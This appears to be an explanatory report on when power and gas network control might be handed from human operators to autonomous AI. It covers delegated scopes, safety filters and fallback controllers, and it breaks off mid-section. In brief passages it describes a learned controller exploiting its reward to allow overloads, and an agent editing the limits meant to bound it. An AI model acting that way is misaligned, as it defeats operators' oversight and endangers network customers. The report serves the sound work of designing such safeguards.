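# Criteria for handing real-time control of power and gas networks from human operators to autonomous AI

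## How power and gas networks are controlled today

Small teams of operators run electricity and gas networks from control rooms day and night, watching live measurements and sending instructions to equipment that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Some teams have recently begun using artificial intelligence (AI) that proposes actions to them. Criteria for handing over real-time control are the conditions such a system would have to meet before it could act on the network without a person approving each action. Those conditions should depend a good deal on what operators decide today, how quickly problems grow in a power line or gas pipe, and how much equipment already acts without human supervision.

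In both power and gas networks, transmission carries energy over long distances at high voltage or high pressure. Distribution then lowers the voltage or pressure to levels that homes and firms can use and delivers the energy locally. The company that runs the transmission network is called the transmission system operator.

### The power control room

A power operator's screens show the flow on each line and transformer, the voltage at each substation, the position of switches, the output of power stations and the frequency of the alternating current, all updated every few seconds. Software combines these readings into one estimate of the network's state, then simulates what would happen if parts of the network failed. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes operators overwhelmed by unnecessary alarms because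 upgraded protection and control equipment keeps sending more data points to the control centre.

Operators have a fairly short list of measures for dealing with a problem. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes those available at TenneT, the transmission operator for the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. The most common is switching, which costs almost nothing. Lines meet in a substation on heavy conductors called busbars, and opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation into two electrical nodes. Power divides among the available paths according to their impedance (their opposition to alternating current), so the split moves some of the flow from an overloaded line onto others.

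If switching is not enough, operators use redispatch, in which generators in a congested area produce less, others make up the difference, and the operator compensates the producers who cut back. Redispatch is also slow, since TenneT has to discuss it with outside parties. Operators control voltage with transformer tap changers, which alter the ratio between a transformer's two sides, and with reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltage without delivering net energy. The measures interact, so a switching action that relieves an overload may disturb the voltage nearby. Some of the work is still manual. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) gives a switching instruction over the telephone as an example of an operator's action.

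Operators must keep current and voltage within limits, because a line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and voltage outside its permitted band can damage equipment. The N-1 rule is more demanding, since it requires the network to stay within limits after the loss of any single major component. Suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts. If each carries 60, both are within their limits, but if one trips, the other has to take 120. The operator must therefore treat the pair as already in breach, and can load the two lines with only 100 megawatts in total, half their combined capacity. Following the rule means considering the state of the network after each possible failure, as well as its present state. Koster reports that operators in critical situations sometimes deliberately give up redundancy for a while to isolate a pocket of congestion, and then watch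 it closely.

Operators often have minutes or hours to make such choices about congestion, but a large imbalance between generation and consumption must be countered within seconds. A power network stores almost no energy in its wires, though its heavy generators hold kinetic energy as they rotate. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down together and the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is f₀ΔP / 2E, where f₀ is the normal frequency (50 hertz in Europe), ΔP the missing power and E the kinetic energy of the rotating machines. With 150 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, the sudden loss of 1 gigawatt lowers the frequency by about 0.17 hertz per second, which would use up a margin of half a hertz in three seconds if nothing reacted. This is too fast for a control-room team to correct by hand. Wind and solar plants connect through power electronics and normally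 add little rotating energy, so the frequency falls faster after such a loss as they replace older stations.

Operators therefore do much of their thinking ahead of time. In think-aloud sessions at TenneT, Koster and colleagues found that uncertainty falls as time pressure rises. A day ahead, operators have time to explore options but are too uncertain to commit to a plan. In real time, the problem is clear, but they need one workable plan quickly.

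### The gas control room

A gas control room looks similar to a power control room but runs at a different pace. Its operators monitor the pressure, flow, temperature and composition of the gas, and the state of compressors and valves. They start, stop and change the speed of compressors, open and close valves to route the gas, and adjust the pressure settings of the stations that feed local networks. They must keep the pressure below a limit that depends on the strength of the pipe and above the level that customers' equipment needs to work properly.

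Gas networks can be controlled at a slower pace than power networks because of linepack, the gas stored under pressure in pipelines, which buffers differences between supply and demand. Power lines have no comparable store. A pipe 100 kilometres long with an inside diameter of 0.9 metres has a volume of about 64,000 cubic metres. If its average pressure drops from 70 to 60 bar, it releases roughly 640,000 cubic metres of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure (real gas gives somewhat more than this ideal-gas estimate). That would cover a supply shortfall of 100,000 cubic metres an hour for over six hours.

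Gas moves through a transmission pipe at a few tens of kilometres an hour, so an operator who brings in more at a coastal terminal may wait hours for the full effect at a distant town, and a poor decision can take just as long to become apparent.

Linepack is large only in wide, high-pressure pipes. Ten kilometres of local main, 15 centimetres across, hold about 177 cubic metres. Adding 18 cubic metres of gas raises the pressure there by a tenth of a bar, several times what household appliances normally receive. A regulator that sticks open and lets in 1,000 cubic metres an hour more than customers burn would cause that rise in about a minute. Low pressure is also dangerous, because flames go out and gas may later flow unburnt into a room. Workers must then visit buildings one by one to restore supply, whereas a power operator can often reconnect a district by closing a switch.

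Gas-fired power stations link the two networks, so a gas shortage can cause an electricity shortage. Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the country's electricity, has developed a portal for gas and electricity staff to work together during a national gas shortage, according to NESO's *Cost Monitoring Framework (CMF) Summary* (2026).

### What already runs without a person

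Both networks rely heavily on conventional automation, which is equipment that follows fixed, fully specified rules. A protection relay measures current and voltage on a line, compares them with its settings, and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the readings indicate a fault. Auto-reclosing then tries the line again after a pause, since the fault was probably caused by lightning and has passed. Governors on generators raise output when the frequency falls, and automatic generation control, a slower central loop, returns the frequency to its target. If the frequency keeps falling, other relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, which is called load shedding. Each special protection scheme carries out a prepared response to a particular fault, such as tripping a generator when the line that exports its power fails.

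Gas networks have older and simpler devices that don't need a computer. In a mechanical pressure regulator, downstream pressure pushes a diaphragm against a spring, and the diaphragm moves the valve. If the regulator fails, a relief valve can vent gas or a slam-shut valve can close the line.

According to Marot and colleagues, operators used to dispatch generation, forecast demand and reconnect lines by hand, but control centres have automated much of this work in recent decades. In 2022 most operators still did planned switching themselves, studied the network before taking equipment out of service, and stepped in during emergencies. Marot and colleagues expected that people would eventually manage only unplanned outages that reclosing does not fix in real time, and that these would be rare.

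The dispute about AI is over decisions that require judgement, not automation as such. An engineer can write the complete rule for a relay in advance, and a colleague can check it. Much of the remaining control-room work depends on judgement because nobody has yet written such a rule for it. For example, an operator who chooses between paying for redispatch and running without redundancy for an hour is weighing money against a fault that will probably not happen, using a forecast that may be wrong, perhaps while a maintenance crew waits.

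### AI in the control room

Where control rooms use AI, they usually use it for decision support, in which software proposes actions and a human operator accepts, changes or rejects them. GridOptions, at TenneT, is a well-documented case. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, while other papers call it "one of the first". The general idea has spread. An investigation by NESO found software for optimising network layout partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States.

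GridOptions recommends ways of reconfiguring substations to relieve congestion. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks had changed the pattern of flows. The tool works from forecasts for the next day. For each time step, it quickly approximates the flows in the permitted configurations, both with everything in service and with single components lost. It keeps the configurations that stay within limits for long stretches. It then assigns a penalty to every move between configurations from one time step to the next, and finds the sequence for the day with the lowest total penalty. It repeats this search with many different weightings of the objectives, such as low loading and few switching actions, because a single weighting would favour only a few of the good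 schedules. Finally, it groups similar schedules, keeps 20 to 30, and checks them in a full simulation before showing them to operators in a table.

The AI here is search and optimisation. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues list machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up later. They report that fairly simple schedules often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, but a detailed analysis over many congested days was still to follow. TenneT first gave operators a fixed shortlist of schedules, because the full search took too long and would have given them a new set of unfamiliar schedules to understand every evening. Each day the software reran only the final checks on the shortlist. The list itself was to change less often, perhaps monthly, after a review with the operators.

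Operators using GridOptions, an AI-based decision-support tool, make all decisions and carry out all actions themselves, according to *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025). The study covered the entire user group of eight senior operators, who scored 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust, which the paper describes as moderate. This is decent evidence that operators can use GridOptions, but the test included no situation in which the tool gave weaker advice, so it leaves open whether they would catch a bad recommendation. The tool was in use for congestion within the coming 24 hours at the last report, a paper by Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos published online in April 2026, and advice still went only from the software to the operator.

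Volta is a NESO programme, and most of its projects are studies, designs or prototypes. NESO's control centre keeps the frequency at 50 hertz by instructing generators and other providers to raise or lower output or consumption. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* explains that Volta is meant to give the centre better forecasts and a new optimiser for choosing these instructions. One part, the Advanced Scheduling Adviser, would recommend which generating units to schedule, from a day ahead to four hours ahead. The control-room team now does this in a heavily manual, 47-step analysis, according to NESO's *Volta* page on the project, which lists it as live with a proposed end in February 2026. Another part, a real-time predictor, would forecast demand. The centrepiece is the Grand Optimiser, on which NESO works with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab X. According to NESO's *The Volta programme*,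 the outputs of this work will be an architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface.

Control-room staff keep the decision in all of this, although Ahmadi's slides give the aim as "enhanced or automated operator decision support", which leaves some room for automation. The slides' roadmap, updated in the third quarter of 2025, runs to the end of 2027 and includes shadowing for the scheduling adviser and the predictor in the control room, and for the end-to-end system. Shadowing normally means running a system on live data and recording its decisions without carrying them out. In April 2026, conference slides from ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, still described Volta as work under way. A month later NESO reported that it had "progressed" real-time prediction and integrated it with other operational platforms. The report does not name Volta, so the link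 is likely but not certain.

For gas, NESO's *Innovation in Action* describes FastPress Alpha+, which uses AI to test future supply and demand scenarios quickly and is moving into its beta phase. The tool helps analysts plan the gas network but does not advise a control room, so it is not a documented gas equivalent of GridOptions or Volta. Gas operators may still use such software.

Some control-room AI now acts without human approval. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, turned a decision-support tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. The tool, called the Optimizer, predicts how much control energy (reserve power that corrects imbalances) the system will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. According to Swissgrid (2026), operators were sceptical of the prototype and hardly used it, partly because it took up so much time, and a team of interns came into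 the control centre to help raise the usage rate. An advisory phase with so little use provides little evidence of how well the advice works when people follow it. Swissgrid reports lower costs and better predictions but gives no figures for either. The task is narrow, and operators regularly check the results.

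## What it means to hand control to an AI system

Handover is the decision to let an AI system exercise autonomous control over a stated set of actions, meaning that it carries them out without a person approving each one. A company has handed over an action if the system would still carry it out when nobody in the control room did anything for the next few minutes. Swissgrid has handed over the activation of control energy, while TenneT has handed over nothing to GridOptions, which only advises.

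### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for such arrangements comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, and has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own and reports less and less to the person, who has no say at level 10. By the test above, autonomous control starts at level 6.

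In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. GridOptions gathers and analyses information with little human involvement, so it scores high on both. Its table of schedules is only about level 3 for deciding, and it does none of the acting. A protection relay does hardly any analysis but opens a breaker at once. Averaging the four levels could put both devices somewhere in the middle of the scale, which would hide the fact that only the relay can operate equipment and cut off a town.

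Four numbers are still too few, because a controller that may only curtail (reduce) the output of one wind farm by 5 megawatts could have the same scores as one that may redispatch a whole country. Railways use a single scale, which runs from manual operation without automatic protection (grade 0) to unattended operation (grade 4). Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) consider this scale as a model for power networks in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. But a train in trouble can usually stop, while a network cannot stop without cutting off its customers. In a network, what the controller may do, and in which circumstances, therefore matters more than its grade.

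### Writing down the delegated scope

A usable handover has to name the functions, the equipment, the network conditions and the period. Together these make up the delegated scope. Here is what one might look like for a zone of ten substations in a power network, with invented figures:

> From 1 March to 31 May, day and night, the controller may choose and carry out actions to relieve any line in the zone that exceeds its permanent rating. It may curtail five named wind and solar farms by up to 40 megawatts in total, charge or discharge one 10-megawatt battery, and operate the busbar couplers at two named substations, each at most twice an hour. It may not act before an overload occurs or reconnect a line that protection has tripped. The delegation applies only while measurements from all ten substations are less than ten seconds old, at most one line is out of service, and no crew is working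 in the zone. If a condition fails, the controller leaves existing curtailment in place, sends no new orders and alerts the operator, who takes over the zone.

And one for a gas distribution district, where pressures are in thousandths of a bar (millibars):

> From 1 May to 30 September, the controller may set the outlet pressure of the district's two regulator stations between 24 and 32 millibars, in steps of at most 1 millibar every five minutes. It must keep the pressure at the far end of the district above 22 millibars. It may not operate valves or change the settings of relief and slam-shut valves. The delegation applies only while both far-end sensors have reported within the last five minutes and no crew is working on the mains. If a condition fails, the stations return to 32 millibars and the controller alerts the operator.

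Leaving out any of the four parts would cause problems. Without the cap on equipment, the power controller could clear a small overload by shutting down every wind farm in the zone. Without the condition about crews, it could close a coupler and send current towards people who believe the conductor is dead. Without an end date, nobody would have to review the evidence again. The parts also affect each other. At 1 millibar every five minutes, the gas controller needs 40 minutes to climb from its lowest setting to its highest, so it must begin well before the evening peak. The company has therefore, in effect, delegated some forecasting too.

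### Three hard cases

A system that only recommends actions counts as decision support under the test, even if its operators accept every recommendation, because nothing happens if the operator walks away. But complete acceptance could mean either that the advice is always good or that nobody checks it (people tend to accept automated advice uncritically, which psychologists call automation bias). Only cases in which the advice was bad can distinguish the two, and TenneT's user study of GridOptions included none. The number of recommendations also limits how carefully operators can check them. An operator who confirms 200 in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, while 2,000 would leave about 14 seconds. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) describes an operator who is formally responsible for security but cannot meaningfully scrutinise what an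 AI system decides. A company that cannot show its operators rejecting bad advice ought to hold the system to the standards for autonomous control, even if a person still approves each action.

A system that acts unless someone vetoes the action within 60 seconds has control, because the action goes ahead if nobody responds. If the system instead drops its proposal after 60 seconds without approval, it is decision support with a deadline. How useful a veto is depends on how quickly the network needs a response. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will trip in five minutes and the remedy takes two, the last time to decide is three minutes after the alarm, which leaves room for a 60-second veto. If the line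 will trip in 90 seconds and the remedy takes 40, only 50 seconds remain and the veto window is too long. On a gas transmission pipe, a minute's delay makes almost no difference, and the company could easily allow a much longer veto window.

In the third case, the AI system only tunes the settings of conventional automation and never gives the network an order. This also hands over control if new settings take effect without approval, and the consequences may stay hidden for months. Take the two parallel lines from the earlier example, each with a limit of 100 megawatts and carrying 60. Suppose the overload relays trip at the equivalent of 125 megawatts, and the AI system lowers that to 115 to spare an ageing conductor. The change has no effect until one line fails and the other has to carry 120 megawatts. The second line then trips too, although the AI system took no action that day. Under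 the old setting, operators would have had some time to reduce the flow. The delegated scope for such a system has to state the permitted range of each setting, and someone has to check the combinations of settings.

### Delegations already in service

Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI champion for clean energy, lists autonomy among the possible changes to the power system, with certain functions running automatically "within defined parameters and safety frameworks". This is close to a delegated scope. In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Yu (2026) judges that such capabilities are neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world. The French transmission operator RTE has nevertheless delegated a task of roughly this kind to its adaptive zone controllers, known as NAZA.

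RTE builds some high-voltage lines too small to carry the highest possible output of wind and solar plants, and pays producers when it has to curtail them. It is installing controllers that can curtail output across an entire zone (RTE, 2025). The purpose is to fit more renewable generation into local grids with less new construction (Ogasawara, Ohno and colleagues, 2026, *Projects for Digital Flexibilities to Optimize the Existing and Future Physical Infrastructure*). A zone has around ten substations, according to Parisot's *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (2025). The controller works within seconds. The protection relays beneath it react in milliseconds, and the control centre above it plans from minutes to days ahead and sends it set-points.

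NAZA uses model predictive control, so unlike a special protection scheme, it works out its response from the state of the zone. The controller measures the flows, uses a model of the zone to predict how they would respond to different orders over a short horizon, and picks the cheapest sequence of orders that respects the limits. It carries out the first step, then starts again. Suppose a line with a limit of 50 megawatts carries 56. Each megawatt removed at wind farm A takes 0.8 off the line, and each megawatt removed at wind farm B takes off 0.3. A battery next to A can absorb 4 megawatts, which takes 3.2 off the line. Removing the other 2.8 would require curtailing 3.5 megawatts at A or 9.3 at B. If curtailment costs the same per megawatt at both farms, the controller charges the battery and curtails A.

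Maeght, in *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, describes the design for three small zones with 10-megawatt batteries. The local controller sends orders to the battery, power plants and switches every five seconds. It has no forecast and takes no preventive action. A higher-level scheduler checks the N-1 rule and prepares the battery in advance. Much of the gain comes from the controller's use of emergency ratings, the higher flows that a line can carry for a limited time. If each of two parallel lines can carry 120 megawatts for ten minutes, and the controller can reliably remove 20 megawatts in that time, the operator can load the pair with 120 megawatts instead of the 100 that the N-1 rule would otherwise allow. But the network then depends on the controller. If the controller and one line fail on the same day, the remaining line stays overloaded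 and protection will probably trip it.

This control method does not use machine learning, though RTE researchers have used it for testing. In *Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies*, Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues (2024) trained a statistical model to predict simulation results so that they could run fewer simulations. Whether NAZA counts as AI depends on whether optimisation does. GridOptions, which advises operators, also uses search and optimisation, and its developers call it AI. It would be odd not to use the same term for NAZA, which acts on the network itself.

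Gas distributors delegate a narrower task, controlling the pressure in a district. A plain regulator holds one outlet pressure all day, which has to be high enough for the farthest customer on the coldest evening. Automated pressure management lowers it when people use less gas, since a leaking pipe loses less at lower pressure. The pressure lost to friction grows roughly with the square of the flow, so if the pressure falls by 10 millibars along the main at peak demand, it falls by only 2.5 at half that flow. To leave 22 millibars at the far end, the station must supply 32 at the peak but only 24.5 at half flow. At half flow, the lower setting reduces the average pressure in the main from about 31 millibars to 23, which cuts leakage by about a quarter if leakage is proportional to pressure.

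The regulator's setting can follow a clock, a table that links pressure to flow, or a sensor at the far end of the district. These methods count as conventional automation because none of them needs machine learning and an engineer can write out each one in full. If a company instead trained a model on past readings to choose the setting, it would be using AI to tune a regulator, as in the third hard case. The mechanical relief and slam-shut valves would still be in place if the model chose a badly wrong setting.

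### What engineers can specify and test

An optimiser such as NAZA allows the most exact specification. Engineers write down the objective, the limits and the model of the network, and can check any proposed action against the limits before sending it. *Tutorial on Congestion Control in Multi-Area Transmission Grids* (2023) reviews an experiment with a related controller on a simulated French grid of 7,019 nodes. The controller curtailed wind farms only when a line reached its limit. The method its designers chose guarantees that lines stay within their limits only after the flows have settled, and the guarantee depends on the measurements and the model. Houdouin and colleagues therefore set out to estimate the probability that no line in a zone becomes overloaded with NAZA in charge. They tested their method on a small network with a simple simulator, so the result is not a safety figure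 for the controllers in service.

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, normally in a simulator, from a numerical reward. Engineers specify the reward, the available actions and the training scenarios, but nobody writes the rule that links a situation to an action. Suppose the reward adds one point for each megawatt-hour of wind energy delivered and subtracts 100 for an overload. A controller that learns this perfectly will allow an overload whenever doing so delivers more than 100 extra megawatt-hours, while an optimiser with a fixed limit would not. Engineers can raise the penalty, but they still have to run the controller through many scenarios to find out what it does, and good performance in one scenario is only weak evidence of how it will perform in a slightly different one. Mussi and colleagues add that reinforcement learning struggles with large networks.

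Language-model agents are programs in which a model trained on text interprets instructions and operates other software. They could use information that is hard to put into equations, such as a maintenance log or a note from the previous shift. A sponsored article in Utility Dive promotes them as an "autopilot" for grid operations, which is evidence only of commercial interest. Engineers can specify exactly which tools an agent may use, but not exactly what an instruction such as "avoid unnecessary switching" means, and test results for one wording may not hold for another. Combining agents with other types of system helps only if the permissions are right. An agent that gets a plan from an optimiser inherits the optimiser's limits, but those limits guarantee nothing if the agent can edit them.

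### The argument for handover

The general case for handing control to AI has four premises: the number of decisions is growing, people cannot keep up, AI performs better than both people and conventional automation, and its failures can be contained.

The most striking figure for the growth in decisions comes from Britain, where the number of instructions that NESO's control room issued to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, according to the UK government. The government does not state the period of the count, but 200,000 instructions would be nearly five a minute over a month, or about one every two and a half minutes over a year. An instruction is not the same as a decision, and software probably accounts for much of the rise because it made small instructions easier to send. NESO's new dispatch software, the Open Balancing Platform, also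 went live in December 2023. *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* (Von Henning, 2024) reports that the bulk dispatch function, relaunched a month later, allows the control room to instruct more batteries simultaneously. The volume of battery dispatch has grown by over 1,000% since the platform started, according to NESO's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. In France, RTE's plan would raise redispatch from nearly 2 terawatt-hours in 2024 to as much as 8 in 2035. Energy volumes do not measure decisions directly, but it is hard to see how redispatch could quadruple without more of them.

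The claim that people cannot keep pace is certainly true of frequency after a large loss, which conventional automation already handles. The British record on slower tasks is less clear. NESO tracks a skip rate, which is roughly how often the control room passes over a cheaper unit and uses a more expensive one. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the rate for batteries fell from an average of 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% a year later. NESO credits many small improvements to data, systems and operations. It says its plans for 2025 also included more dispatch engineers, one of them covering batteries around the clock. People with better tools and more colleagues were improving while their workload grew. But 38% is still high, and a company can't keep adding engineers in proportion to the number of batteries.

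Even if human operators cannot keep up, the remedy need not be AI. Advocates of AI have to show that it outperforms both the operators and the best conventional automation on the same task under the same conditions. The numerical comparison with human control matters most for deciding when to hand over control. The benefits also vary by application. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a model of one very cold week in Europe, in which AI that adjusted heating and cooling in buildings cut average costs by around 10%, while automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing. In thousands of further simulations, the performance of the whole grid began to decline as more of its operators acquired AI, because those without it could not interpret the others' unexpected actions. A controller that improves performance in its own area may therefore worsen it in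 neighbouring areas, and a test confined to the controller's own area would miss this.

NAZA shows how to contain failures, since it acts in one small zone, with protection relays beneath it and operators above. But separate zones may run the same software. If each of 50 controllers fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, any two will fail together on one day in a million. But if the failures come from a shared programming error that the same weather triggers everywhere, all 50 will fail together on one day in 1,000. Shared suppliers create a similar risk, and the UK government gives the example of a single cloud provider serving both the system operator and major generators. RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in emergencies that its training data hardly covers. Operators also have the least attention to spare in those emergencies. In gas distribution, restoring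 supply house by house can continue for days after the controller has recovered.

The argument for handing over control is much stronger for a narrow delegation than for a network that runs itself. Marot and colleagues rejected a self-running network in 2020, writing that operating such a large critical system requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which only humans could reasonably provide "today". Their point about explanation has less force against an optimiser, because its records can show which line limit led to which order. People can also answer for the scope they delegate without approving each action inside it, provided they understood what they were delegating. Marot and colleagues accepted that some tasks could be automated away, but had a more practical worry that operators who mostly watch will lose the skill to step in.

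Marot's published position on power seems to have changed little since then. The 2022 paper on control centres predicted that automation would leave operators to handle only rare, unplanned outages, which goes somewhat further than the 2020 text. Of the five 2020 authors, only Marot is among the 32 who signed the later paper by Mussi and colleagues. That paper lists autonomous operation as one way people and AI can share decisions, and describes systems for railways and air traffic that would carry out their own plans. For the power grid, it still proposes an assistant that recommends actions to an operator.

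## Keeping the system's actions within limits

A delegated scope limits a system's actions only if something enforces it. Engineers call a system with enforced limits "bounded", but the word covers three separate claims. A limit on reach means the system can operate only certain equipment. A limit on size means each action stays within a stated amount and rate. A limit on state means the network remains safe after the action.

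None of these claims implies another. The power controller in the earlier example can reach only the equipment named in its scope, but that alone would not stop it from curtailing all five wind and solar farms completely within a second. Limits on reach and size together do not keep the network safe either. Closing a permitted coupler once an hour stays within both limits but may overload a neighbouring line. The network's state can also become unsafe while the AI system does nothing, for example when a line trips. Conversely, a controller could keep every flow within its limit by operating a switch outside its scope, next to a maintenance crew. It could also hold a gas pipe at a safe pressure while changing a compressor's speed so often that the machine wears out.

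Limits on the system's reach, the size of its actions and the state of the network each need different evidence. A company can check reach by listing the commands that the equipment accepts, and size by putting a limiter in front of each device. A limit on state requires predicting what the network will do next, so it is only as reliable as the model and measurements used for the prediction.

On gas pipelines, limiting how fast control settings can change also makes the prediction more reliable. *Linear System Analysis and Optimal Control of Natural Gas Dynamics* (2023) warns that rapidly varying compressor control could expose a pipeline to unsafe conditions, which operators avoid by acting slowly. The four simplified models it compares give similar results when gas withdrawals vary at fewer than five cycles an hour, but their results differ at higher frequencies.

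Safe limits also differ from the operating envelope, the range of network states and inputs for which the AI system has been shown to work. Suppose engineers trained and tested a controller with demand between 60% and 100% of nominal, and demand falls to 50% on a sunny public holiday. Every line and voltage may still be within limits, but nobody has evidence of what the controller will do. The company therefore has to make staying within the envelope a condition of the delegation.

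### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a separate, simpler component that checks each proposed action and blocks or alters it if it would break a limit. It relies on a number, h, for the margin between the network's state and the limit. The margin is positive in a safe state, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A common type of filter lets each step use up no more than a fixed fraction, γ, of the remaining margin:

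> h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter chooses the action u closest to the AI system's proposal. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter changes nothing. The function h is called a control barrier function if there is always an action that meets the condition. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) credits the discrete-time version to Agrawal and Sreenath in 2017.

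Suppose the pressure in a local gas main is 70 millibars and the upper limit is 75, which the Scottish Government's *SGN Gas Network* gives as the top of the low-pressure range used by the British gas distributor SGN. The margin is 5 millibars. With γ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 0.8 × 5 = 4 millibars, so the pressure may rise to 71 at most. If the AI system proposes a rise of 3 millibars, which would leave a margin of only 2, the filter cuts the rise to 1.

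Suppose the pressure is 70 millibars, the limit is 75, and a filter lets each step use at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. With γ = 0.2, if the AI system keeps asking for an increase of 3 millibars, the filter allows 1, then 0.8, then 0.64. After ten steps the pressure is about 74.5, and it never reaches 75. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that after k steps the margin is at least (1 − γ)^k times the original margin, so it cannot turn negative if it started positive. With γ = 1 the filter would allow the full 5 millibars at once. With γ = 0.05 it would allow only 0.25 millibars in the first step, which may be too slow for an evening peak.

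When the filter can adjust several things, "closest" needs a definition. In the earlier example of two wind farms, each extra megawatt from farm A adds 0.8 megawatts to a line's flow, and each extra megawatt from farm B adds 0.3. The line carries 45 megawatts and its limit is 50. The AI system proposes to relax curtailment so that A produces 4 megawatts more and B 2 more, which would add 3.8 megawatts to the line's flow. With γ = 0.2, the filter can allow an increase of only 1 megawatt. If it minimises the sum of the squared changes to the proposal, A may produce about 0.9 megawatts more and B about 0.85 more. If it minimises the energy lost, A may produce only 0.5 megawatts more, while B keeps its full 2. This technical choice therefore affects which producer loses income.

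Switching allows no compromise, because a coupler is either open or closed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a filter that simulates each action a learned controller proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. Malik found that methods focused only on safety were too conservative.

Filters appeal to network companies because they work without knowledge of how the AI system reaches its proposals. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that grid operators may be unable to verify each new controller and that manufacturers may refuse to share their algorithms. A filter is also an example of the "guardrails" that Ofgem, the British energy regulator, mentions in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026).

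The hard part is finding a valid h. The distance to the limit works as h for the gas main if the regulator can always stop the pressure rise in time, but it doesn't work for frequency. If the frequency is 49.6 hertz and falling by 0.17 hertz per second, it will cross a limit of 49.5 in 0.6 seconds, before most reserves can respond. A valid h has to treat that state as unrecoverable. Engineers often settle for an h that also rules out some states from which the network could still recover. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes this as a trade-off for smooth corrections, and for a network company it means unused capacity.

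### Filters in simulation and in service

In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) added a filter to the existing controllers of simulated generators. One of their test networks had 39 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect. When they raised all loads by 20% within two seconds, the unfiltered network's voltage collapsed after 2.61 seconds. The filtered network survived to the end of the 3.8-second simulation, but its voltage still left the permitted band because the filter could adjust the generators only by a limited amount. With a 15% rise, the filter reduced the worst breach by a factor of 5.6 but did not eliminate it.

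Albustami and colleagues also proved that the frequency of the 39-bus network would stay within its limits for every disturbance close to a forecast. The proof covers 2.5 seconds of a gentle 2% rise in load and took about eight minutes to compute. It does not cover the stressed cases, where operators would most need a guarantee. An attempt to prepare the method for a 140-bus network did not finish in a practical time, and the simulated French grid mentioned earlier is much larger, with 7,019 nodes.

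AI already adjusts pressure on live gas distribution networks. In a six-month trial that SGN and the technology company Utonomy began in southern England in October 2024, an AI-driven platform automatically changed the pressure in response to demand and weather. According to Enlit World, it lowered the pressure at regulator stations by up to 31%, and the companies project a 16% cut in methane emissions. DNV, an engineering consultancy, says the wider project aims to create set-point schedules that the stations apply automatically, so the AI system tunes conventional automation.

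The lower limit on pressure matters more here. In the gas district described earlier, a 31% cut would reduce the station's pressure from 32 millibars to about 22, the minimum for the far end. That would be safe only when customers burn very little gas, although SGN's stations may start from higher pressures. A filter for this task has to calculate the margin at the far end of the district, not at the station.

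### A trusted controller in reserve

A safety filter corrects individual actions, whereas the Simplex architecture transfers control from a complex advanced controller to a simple baseline controller. The advanced controller can be an unverified AI system. The baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to trust, and a decision module switches between the two. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to the 1990s and explains that engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance.

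The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller early enough for that controller to keep the network within its limits. Suppose the pressure at the far end of a gas district must stay above 22 millibars, and the baseline controller can raise it by 1 millibar every five minutes. On the worst evening, growing demand lowers the pressure by 1.5 millibars every five minutes for 20 minutes. Even with the baseline controller running, the pressure then falls by 0.5 millibars every five minutes, or 2 millibars in total. The decision module must therefore switch while the pressure is still above 24 millibars.

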